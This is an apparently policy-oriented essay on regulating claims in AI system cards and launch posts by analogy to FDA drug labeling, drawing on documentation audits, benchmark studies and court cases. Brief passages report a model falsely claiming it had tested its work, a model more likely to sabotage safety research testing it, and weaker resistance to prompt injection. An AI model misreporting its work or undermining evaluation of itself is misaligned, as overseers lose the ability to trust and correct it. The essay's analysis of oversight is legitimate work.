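# Should claims in AI model documentation be regulated like drug labeling?

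## What AI model documentation and drug labels are

AI developers publish documents about the models they release, stating what a model can do, how safe it is and where it fails. Developers mostly decide which tests to report, in what words and in what order, and no US regulator approves the text before a model goes on sale.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for medicines, must approve a prescription drug before a company may sell it, and it approves the wording of the drug's label at the same time. The label is therefore a condition of a license to sell, unlike a model card, its nearest counterpart in AI.

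### One release, two documents

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model. Most people who read about it probably started with the launch post, which calls the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models, and a table in the post shows the model's scores beside those of other leading models. The post then cites a report from the payments company Stripe that the model reworked a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job Anthropic estimated would take a whole team more than two months. A selection of comments from customers with early access follows. Much of the post's second half discusses the danger that people will misuse the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the filters meant to stop them, which Anthropic concedes will sometimes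 catch harmless requests.

Anthropic referred readers to a second document, its *System Card* (2026), for the full results. Its table of contents lists sections up to page 316. On page 3, the company reports that the model had become worse in some respects at answering users who talk about suicide and self-harm, and says that new instructions in its own app had largely fixed the problem. Page 39 describes a case in which the model falsely claimed to have tested a piece of work from end to end. Results on factual hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, begin on page 139. The launch post includes none of these three things. Anthropic published them the same day, but in a document that a buyer comparing models may never open.

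### Model cards, system cards and release notes

The model card is the oldest of these formats. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it because developers were releasing models with very little information about how well they worked, and the people who discovered the errors were often the people whom the errors hurt. Their example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The remedy was to be a record of one or two pages in nine sections:

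- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as the groups of people or the conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The developer would also list out-of-scope uses in the intended use section, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

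When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they cited a 1998 FDA rule requiring companies to break down trial results by age, gender and race, and asked developers to do the same with test results for models. Unlike the FDA rule, their proposal was voluntary. Developers could tailor the sections to the case, and the section on model details was not meant to force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their two example cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each had a single task, so "intended use" was easy to fill in. It is much harder to fill in for a model that people use for anything from tax questions to protein design.

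The format spread quickly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed some 32,000 model cards and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This is an early hint that documentation can work as promotion even when its author means only to inform. But the intended reader was usually a specialist. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 published schemes for documenting AI and found that developers made up 61 percent of the intended audience and end users 11 percent.

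Arnold and colleagues also distinguish documents about a model from documents about a system. A model-level document gives performance, limitations and guidance on use. A system-level document covers the model, the components around it and the setting in which people use it. The distinction matters for the June release, in which Anthropic sold one underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners. When a Fable 5 user asks about cybersecurity, a filter may pass the question to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Someone who saw only the underlying model's scores would expect Fable 5 to be better at cybersecurity than it is.

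System cards have also grown. According to *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (Workroom Productions, 2026), by James Lyndsay, who trains software testers, the card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had 6 pages of assessment, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200 pages. The first figure counts only the assessment and the second counts the whole document, so they don't show a thirtyfold increase. But the 2026 card also covers a wider range of subjects, including honesty and evasion, the risks of deployment, the model's responses to an irritating repetitive prompt, and an analysis by a psychologist. Lyndsay warns fellow testers that they can't realistically expect to understand such a card in a few minutes.

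Developers do not agree on which documents a release should have. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covered its GPT-5.2 models in *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which refers readers to two earlier cards for most of its approach to safety and to a blog post for a description of the models. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI also published a safety overview.

The remaining type is release notes, the launch post or change log that a company publishes when it releases or updates a model. They usually contain the most prominent claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

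### How the United States regulates what drug companies claim

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug must first satisfy the FDA that the drug is safe and that it works. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that has examined the FDA as a possible template for AI regulation, says the agency weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. A more effective drug may have worse side effects, so the agency cannot judge safety and effectiveness separately. FDA staff and the company agree on the trials' end points, which are the outcomes that will show whether the drug does what the company claims. The FDA then approves the drug for particular uses, which the law calls indications. In 1950 a federal appeals court ruled that the directions on a drug label must include the condition for which the company offers the drug.

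The FDA approves a drug's prescribing information, which most people call the label. This document, written mainly for doctors, covers the drug's uses, dosing, risks and evidence. Everything the company then issues to sell the drug is either promotional labeling, such as brochures and mailings to doctors, or advertising, such as television commercials and medical journal ads. The company writes this material itself, normally without advance approval, but the material must be consistent with the prescribing information. A company whose labeling is false or misleading commits the federal offense of misbranding.

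Congress built this system in three main steps. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned misbranded drugs from interstate commerce, but it did not require companies to submit anything before sale, and the government had to prove that a label was false and misleading (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). In 1911, in a case about a worthless cancer remedy, the Supreme Court held that the act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity but not false claims to cure. A 1912 amendment covered such claims only if the seller intended to defraud, which prosecutors found hard to prove. In one case, a jury sided with a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes, even though the government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it. The second step came after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made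 with a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people in 1937. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it and to label drugs with adequate directions for use. It also ended the need to prove intent, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The third step followed reports that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required companies to supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective. Under the 1938 act, an application had succeeded automatically if the FDA let a deadline pass, but now the agency had to approve each one expressly.

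The 1962 amendments also divided oversight of drug advertising between two agencies. In 1938 Congress had put drug advertising under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. In 1962 it moved prescription drug advertising to the FDA. The FTC still oversees advertising for nonprescription drugs and most other products, including AI. Advertisers under the FTC need no license, but they must have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it, a duty lawyers call substantiation. The AI Now Institute points out that the FTC can already use this requirement to ask AI companies for proof of their public claims about their products.

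Federal law regulated claims about drugs before it required approval to sell them. For 32 years it punished false labels without requiring any approval, and for another 24 it required proof of safety but not of effectiveness. Some other products still have labeling rules but need no approval. Hazardous household chemicals, for instance, have had to carry prominent warnings since 1960. A legislature could therefore adopt labeling rules like those for drugs for AI without also requiring approval. Whether the rules would work alone is less certain, and the early history is discouraging. The diabetes case failed under a law that banned false claims but required no approval. Steven Galson, who directed the FDA's drug center, told Meadows that many drugs on the market before 1962 were ineffective for their labeled uses. Galson spoke for the agency that gained from the reform, but in 1966 the FDA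 did commission a review of 4,000 drugs that it had approved on safety alone.

Licensing also limits how fast drugs and their labels can change. Under a 1992 law, the FDA committed to reviewing new drug applications within 10 months by 2002. Anthropic released three models in five months: Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 (the date on its *System Card*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Sixteen days after the June launch, Anthropic corrected the risk rating for misaligned behavior in the summary of Fable 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. It recorded the correction in a public changelog and needed no one's approval. A drug company generally needs FDA approval to change its label, though it may add some warnings before obtaining approval.

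### Evidence, placement and promotion

People debating an "FDA for AI" tend to compare the whole agency with the whole AI industry. The AI Now Institute calls this comparison a blunt instrument and divides the FDA's work into approval before sale, monitoring after sale, and the production of information. Regulating claims in documentation raises three narrower questions, which a legislature could answer separately.

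A rule on what evidence a claim needs would determine whether a developer may print scores from different tasks side by side. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on 14 benchmarks. The cybersecurity row gives percentages for Anthropic's own models and one from OpenAI, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from different tasks. The rule would also determine how much customers' comments in a launch post count as evidence. Drug law is strict on this point. An appeals court held in 1970 that commercial success alone is not substantial evidence that a drug is safe and effective.

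Anthropic is not currently required to print a model's limitations alongside the uses it recommends. On the same product page, Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for scientific research and writes that it can find new analytical methods for difficult computations in physics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for that release, quotes a passage from the evaluation of biological threats in which Anthropic reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the same underlying model, including a tendency to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Both statements can be true, since they concern different fields, but a scientist deciding whether to rely on the model would want to read them together.

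The type of document is a poor guide to whether a claim about an AI model is promotion or information. Anthropic writes in the summary of its June system card that the model shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, another OpenAI model. These are useful test results, but a company would also choose to publish them to promote its model. An FDA reviewer who doubts a drug advertisement can compare it with the approved label. AI models have no approved label, so a similar rule for AI would first have to specify which document to use for that comparison.

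## How well AI documentation supports its claims today

AI models have no approved label, so researchers check a developer's claims against whatever evidence the developer has published. Documentation can fail in four ways. A claim can be false, such as a test score the model did not get. It can be unsupported, meaning that the developer has not given adequate evidence for it, though it may well be true. It can be uncheckable, meaning that nobody outside the company can see or reproduce the evidence, even if that evidence is excellent. Finally, the developer can omit facts that readers need, and these omissions can be serious even if every sentence in the document is accurate.

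### Unsupported and uncheckable claims

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that runs the same tests on many developers' models. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the policies of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Of the claims, 38.1 percent were well supported, 20.1 percent were unsubstantiated, and about 42 percent fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated.

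These figures include HELM's reports, which come from outside testers rather than developers. They also depend on the grader's judgment. Because 42 percent of claims received the middle grade, slightly stricter or more lenient grading could change the totals a good deal. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 percent for the well-supported share, almost exactly the interval you would get if the 412 claims were independent. They probably aren't, since each document supplied four or five claims on average and an author who is careless with one claim is likely to be careless with others. The real interval around 38 percent is therefore wider, though not wide enough to include a majority.

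Chaudhury applied a stricter test in *From Claim to Check*, another 2026 ICML paper, by checking whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, 21 percent passed. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with so few claims the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. Claims failed most often because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation. A developer could fix the first two problems by writing more carefully. The third is harder to fix because it may require the company to share test questions, software or a version of the model that it wants to keep private.

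*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports the same difficulties on a larger scale. It proposes a common record of test results and applies it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. It finds systematic gaps, and says readers cannot reliably compare results from different sources or trace a summary claim back to its evidence.

### Which benchmarks developers choose to show

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 major developers named in their launch announcements for 139 models released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, about 63 percent appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5 percent in only one release. The most common, a set of problems from a 2025 US mathematics competition for school students, appeared in only 47 percent of the announcements. A buyer who compares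 two models by their announcements will often find few tests in common. Some of this variety is to be expected, because the releases included models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests.

Developers also changed their descriptions of the same test from one release to the next. LiveCodeBench is designed to measure coding ability, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI switched its label from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The scores may all be accurate, but success on coding problems is weak evidence of general reasoning ability. A developer can thus turn a well-supported claim into an unsupported one by changing the heading above the score. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes overgeneralized claims as common and advises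 policymakers to compare what a developer claims with what the benchmark tested.

Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reviewed the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions and reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only ones. More than 60 percent of the mentions of the benchmark that Baack and colleagues counted came after that review. They also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and that OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

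None of the 231 benchmarks covered bias, potential harms or safety. Developers usually put such results in model cards, which the study excluded, so this finding applies only to the announcements. A single author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the choices, and one year of data cannot show a trend. The most important limit is that Baack and colleagues could see only the tests that developers published. Their data show that developers choose different tests from one another, but showing whether they choose tests that make their models look good would also require the unpublished results.

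### A long system card under review

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is very long, but outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a team led by Michael Riegler at the Norwegian research institute Simula. Some of these results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary evaluation methods. Others need a very large amount of computing power, or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. The team compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. When Simula published the review, outsiders could not test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export control directive.

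Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged Anthropic's card better than theirs in two respects. The card gave more information about how the models compared with competitors and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. Even so, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

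Simula's harshest criticism was about emphasis. The card includes tests in which the UK government's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behavior. The models had also become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts malicious text to change a model's instructions. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula says it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest case of presenting the model as better than the evidence shows. None of the four faults quite fits this case, since the facts are in the card and a reviewer with a checklist would pass it.

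Simula's verdict is one team's qualitative judgment, and a sevenfold increase from a very low rate may still leave the rate low. The team also noted comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so it does not present the problem as unique to Anthropic.

### What developers leave out

Omissions are the oldest finding in this research. *What's documented in AI?* used data from October 2022, when fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a card at all. The researchers searched the 32,111 existing cards for keywords to see which standard sections they contained:

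| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were thus far more likely to explain how they had made a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections discussed actual results. A keyword search can detect a section but cannot establish whether its contents are true or complete. Many of these cards also came from individuals and small teams, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a large company publishes in 2026. They do show that when documentation was voluntary and anyone could release a model, most people skipped the parts that might discourage users.

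*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examines far fewer cards, but more closely. It checks ten cards against a list of 43 things that a card should explain, drawn from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation schemes and three earlier studies. Five of the cards were a random sample from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five came from the 30 most popular models on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the training or test data, process and results. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five popular ones. Developers stressed capabilities and reliability and tended to neglect fairness, explainability and the user's autonomy. Ten cards are too few to give meaningful percentages, and one author did most of the coding in each round. The list is also debatable, because leaving out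 autonomy is an omission only if a model card should discuss it.

The best-known measure for large companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had added questions and companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release. The index does not test whether disclosures are accurate, so a company could earn a high score with incorrect claims.

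### An evaluator with inside access

All of these researchers worked from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has also seen some of Anthropic's internal evidence while reviewing the company's risk reports. These reports are separate from Anthropic's system cards and assess the dangers of its models as a group.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model inside the company, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found a small false statement in the survey summary, which counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion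 based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The disagreement over the August report was more serious. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had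 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not plainly false, but it omitted how close that estimate was to a twofold speedup and that the company thought the real figure might be higher. News coverage repeated the simpler version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

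Outside readers cannot fully check METR's side either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish, which may be true, but readers have to take it on trust. Giving an evaluator inside access can therefore help correct a developer's claim without letting the public check the corrected version.

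### False claims and harm to readers

Unsupported claims, uncheckable claims and omissions are all common in the documents that researchers have examined. Nobody knows how common false claims are, because none of these studies tried to count them. Mahule and Chaudhury graded the evidence offered for claims, and Simula reviewed a document without running the models. Some false claims have been found, including the miscounted survey answer and the false accuracy figures over which the FTC has brought cases against sellers of AI products. But the small number of proven falsehoods in system cards is not evidence that the cards are accurate. Measuring the error rate would require repeating the tests behind a sample of claims, and the obstacles that Chaudhury and Simula describe would prevent this for many of the most important claims.

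There is even less evidence on whether readers are harmed. Chaudhury plausibly argues that developers' claims can influence purchasing and government oversight, but the audit measured neither. The closest thing to an experiment is in *What's documented in AI?*. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately, but this does not show whether people chose better or worse models as a result, or whether inaccurate cards harm anyone. To find that out, researchers would need to know what people did with a model after reading about it, and developers publish very little about how people use their models.

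## Which statements count as claims, and for what use

Mahule and Chaudhury had to decide which sentences in AI documentation were claims before they could audit the claims. A regulator would have to do the same, since a developer can owe evidence only for statements that assert something. US advertising law and drug law already define what counts as a claim, and most of their definitions fit AI documentation with little change. A drug claim also includes the use for which the company offers the product, and this part is much harder to apply to AI.

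### What makes a statement a claim

An objective claim is a statement about a product that evidence can show to be true or false. "The model scored 80 percent on this test" is an objective claim, unlike "a delight to work with." The FTC (1984) holds in a policy statement on advertising that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies to buyers that they have a reasonable basis for it. The FTC expects an advertiser who writes "tests prove" to have those tests.

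Advertisers also make implied claims, which are factual messages that a reasonable reader takes from an advertisement without any sentence stating them. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) looks for implied claims in the document as a whole, including in how the seller places phrases next to each other. If an advertisement has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers do not have to guard against every misreading, though. For example, an American baker may sell Danish pastry even if a few customers believe that all of it comes from Denmark.

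Net impression is the message that a reasonable reader takes from the whole communication. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline, and a routine disclaimer may not correct it either. The standard depends on the audience, so the FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, a footnote about test settings might be clear enough for engineers who read a system card but useless to people who see only the launch post.

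Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not act against it. Whether a phrase is puffery depends heavily on context. *Puffery or Not?* (2026), an article by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a July 2026 decision about the slogan "World's Best Smelling Sunscreen" by the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the advertising industry. NAD considered the slogan puffery when it stood alone, such as on a sign, because buyers would not expect the company to have compared every sunscreen in the world. On the company's website, the slogan appeared with a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and a count of 13,457 reviews, so NAD treated it as a factual claim about customers' preferences and found it unsupported. The FTC does not consider itself bound by decisions of self-regulatory bodies, but NAD's reasoning follows the FTC's approach.

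For most products, the FTC treats an omission as misleading only if the missing fact qualifies something that the seller claimed or that buyers could reasonably expect. Drug law goes further. Under 21 U.S.C. 321(n), which FDA's *Labeling Requirements* restates, labeling can be misleading if it fails to reveal facts that matter in light of the company's claims, or facts about what may happen when people use the product as the labeling directs or in ways that are "customary or usual". A company can therefore break this rule without claiming anything about the use in question. Congress gave the FTC similar wording for advertisements of food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, but not of AI models.

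### The Cruise case and undefined terms

A dispute over self-driving cars shows how a court read technical language. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian after another vehicle threw her into its path. The car stopped and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. Investors sued in a federal court in Michigan, alleging that the companies had misled them about the accident and what the cars could do. The case was first known as *Shamoon v. General Motors*. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. She examined the companies' phrases separately in her opinion, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

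Executives had told investors that Cruise's cars had "Level 4" autonomy. The term comes from a taxonomy by SAE, an engineering society, which requires a Level 4 system to do all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and to bring the car to a stable stop when it cannot continue the trip. The investors alleged that the cars often stalled in traffic lanes and that remote operators directed the driving 2 to 4 percent of the time. Cars like that would not meet the definition, so Kumar found that the investors had plausibly alleged a false statement.

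The companies had also called the cars "fully driverless". According to the complaint, Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed this part of the case because GM and Cruise had consistently explained that "fully driverless" meant that no safety driver sat in the car, and none did. But Cruise's chief executive had also told investors that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". Kumar held that a reasonable investor could take this to mean no human input at all, and that the investors had adequately alleged that it was false. She dismissed the challenge to the statement that the cars were "safer than a human driver" because the complaint described erratic driving by Cruise's cars but included no figures for human drivers to compare it with.

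The ruling is limited as a precedent. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so nobody has established that the cars fell short of Level 4. Securities fraud also requires intent or recklessness. Of the contested statements about the technology, only those about Level 4 and the related permits met that requirement, and only when they came from Cruise and two of its executives, so the "out of the loop" claim failed. GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss report in *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) that Kumar later dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers. According to Law360's page on *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*, the investors were still pursuing the case in mid-2026, when they asked to sue as a class.

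AI developers use many terms that have no equivalent of the SAE taxonomy. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, conclude from the Cruise ruling that a company that adopts a term from a recognized standard may turn puffery into a testable claim. All three are partners at a law firm, and they advise AI companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language. If companies follow this advice, they will benefit legally from being vague. But plain language does not always protect them. Kumar found "the human out of the loop" specific enough to be false, even though it contains no technical term.

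If an AI term has no agreed definition, a court would probably look at how the developer explained the term and whether the developer kept to that explanation. If the developer never explained it, the court would have to ask what reasonable readers understood it to mean. A published standard would make the outcome easier to predict. An engineering society defined Level 4 driving automation, so a standards body could define some AI terms without waiting for a legislature.

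### Six typical AI statements

The same definitions can be applied to sentences of the kind that developers print in launch posts and system cards.

| Statement | Can anyone test it? | What it implies | An omission that would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80 percent" on a coding benchmark | Yes, with access to the test and the model | The model is about that good at real coding work, and rivals' scores in the same row are comparable | The models attempted different tasks, or the developer counted the best of several attempts |
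| "State of the art" | Yes, if the developer names the tests | No available model does better | The comparison leaves out a stronger rival |
| "PhD-level" | Only after someone defines it | The model can do the work of a trained researcher | The evidence consists only of exam questions |
| "Our safest model yet" | In part, once the developer says which risks it measured | No serious risk has increased since earlier models | The model became worse in one area, such as responding to users at risk of self-harm |
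| "Hallucinates less" | Yes, with a named test and a named comparison | Users will meet fewer false statements in ordinary use | The model makes fewer errors only because it declines more questions |
| "We found no evidence of a dangerous capability" | Yes as a report of a search, but it cannot prove absence | Competent testers looked hard enough to find one | The testers had little time, or tested only a version with its safety filters on |

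The benchmark percentage is the easiest claim to check, but buyers mostly care about the implied claim about how a model will perform on their own work. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between measured capabilities and performance on real tasks as often quite tenuous, partly because benchmark tasks seldom resemble what people do with the models. A correct score under the heading "coding" could therefore be true as an express claim, yet imply without support that the model will do well on a buyer's own coding work.

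"State of the art" resembles the sunscreen slogan in that it might be puffery on a billboard but is a claim about the scores when it appears above a table of them. The phrase in Anthropic's June launch post, "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", is narrower and so easier to support. NAD applied a similar distinction to an AI product in August 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. SafelyYou, which sells a system that detects falls in care homes, supplied data on more than 143,000 falls. NAD still rejected "industry-leading", and it rejected "proven to reduce falls" because the company's own report ruled out conclusions about cause. It accepted a claim of 40 percent fewer falls "in the senior living communities we serve". Limiting the claim to actual customers was enough for NAD, although the distinction is imperfect because saying that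 the system reduces falls is a causal claim either way.

"PhD-level" is closer to "fully driverless". A developer who always explained it as a score on a particular exam would have a good defense if the score was correct. Without that explanation, some readers will take it to mean exam knowledge, and others the ability to carry out years of original research. Both readings are reasonable, and under the FTC's approach the developer would be liable if either was false.

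The phrase "our safest model yet" has no common definition that readers can rely on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the industry has no clear public standard for calling a model safe or dangerous. Adding "we believe" would not necessarily stop the phrase from being a claim, because the FTC treats an opinion as a claim if readers reasonably take it as a statement of fact. Who must supply the evidence depends on who brings the case. The Cruise investors lost on "safer than a human driver" because they had no comparison to offer, whereas FTC rules require the advertiser to have the comparison before publishing. Net impression, under which a document can mislead even if each sentence is accurate, also covers the problem that Simula found in Anthropic's June system card, where unfavorable safety results appeared beneath a reassuring headline.

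Of the six statements, "We found no evidence" needs the most care, because a developer can more easily say it after a weak test. The FTC holds that an advertisement may imply more support than it states, and that the advertiser must then have the support readers would expect. Under that standard, a developer who ran a short test could not defend the statement merely by showing that the test found nothing.

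### Intended use and the general-purpose objection

Unlike most AI claims, a drug claim names a disease, the patients who should take the drug and the dose. Companies then test the drug against end points that suit that use, as the AI Now Institute explains. Under the federal rule *Drugs; adequate directions for use*, directions may be inadequate if they omit any purpose the company intends for the drug.

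Companies might try to avoid this rule by leaving a purpose unstated, so the FDA defines intended use broadly. Under 21 CFR 201.128, it means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company writes or says, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. When the FDA revised the definition in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), it rejected the argument that only promotional claims should count. It cited four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that the statute refers to intended uses, not claimed ones. The majority had left the question open.

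General-purpose models have no indication, and many critics conclude that drug rules cannot apply to them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against approval before release, argues that "These aren't pills designed and tested for a specific use." Carpenter (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons that FDA-style licensing fits advanced AI poorly. Wang and colleagues argue that a system built for one task, such as credit scoring, gives evaluators a clear target, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results. Developers train a language model to predict missing words, which gives evaluators no comparable target. People then use it for hiring, legal drafting and children's stories, which carry different risks. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size, so rules for the model as a whole tend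 to be broad but shallow.

This is a strong argument against making developers prove that a model is safe and effective for every use, but a much weaker one against a rule about claims. A drug company must prove that its drug is safe and effective only for the uses it wants on the label, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. A rule for AI could likewise apply to each use that a developer claims. If a developer advertises a model for finding security flaws in code, evaluators know which task to test. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend regulating use cases instead of technical properties, although they mean the applications that people build and deploy, not developers' advertising.

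The FDA already uses makers' claims to draw a similar line for health software. In January 2026, MeriTalk reported, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would not regulate software that simply provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google", but would regulate wearable devices whose makers advertise them as medical grade.

A complete AI claim might specify the task, the users and conditions, and the model's version and settings, much as a drug claim specifies a disease, a population and a dose. "Advanced reasoning" specifies none of these. A regulator could ask the developer to narrow such a claim or support it across a representative range of tasks, but choosing that range would bring back the problem Wang and colleagues describe. Regulating claims also gives developers a reason to name fewer uses, although some state laws now require transparency reports to state intended uses.

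### A coding model that people ask for medical advice

Suppose a developer advertises a model only for coding, but many users ask it about their medicines. A rule limited to claims would require evidence about coding and none about medicine. This example is realistic because, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. EU device law has a similar gap, because it covers software only if the manufacturer intends a medical purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers that intention difficult or even impossible to prove for a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

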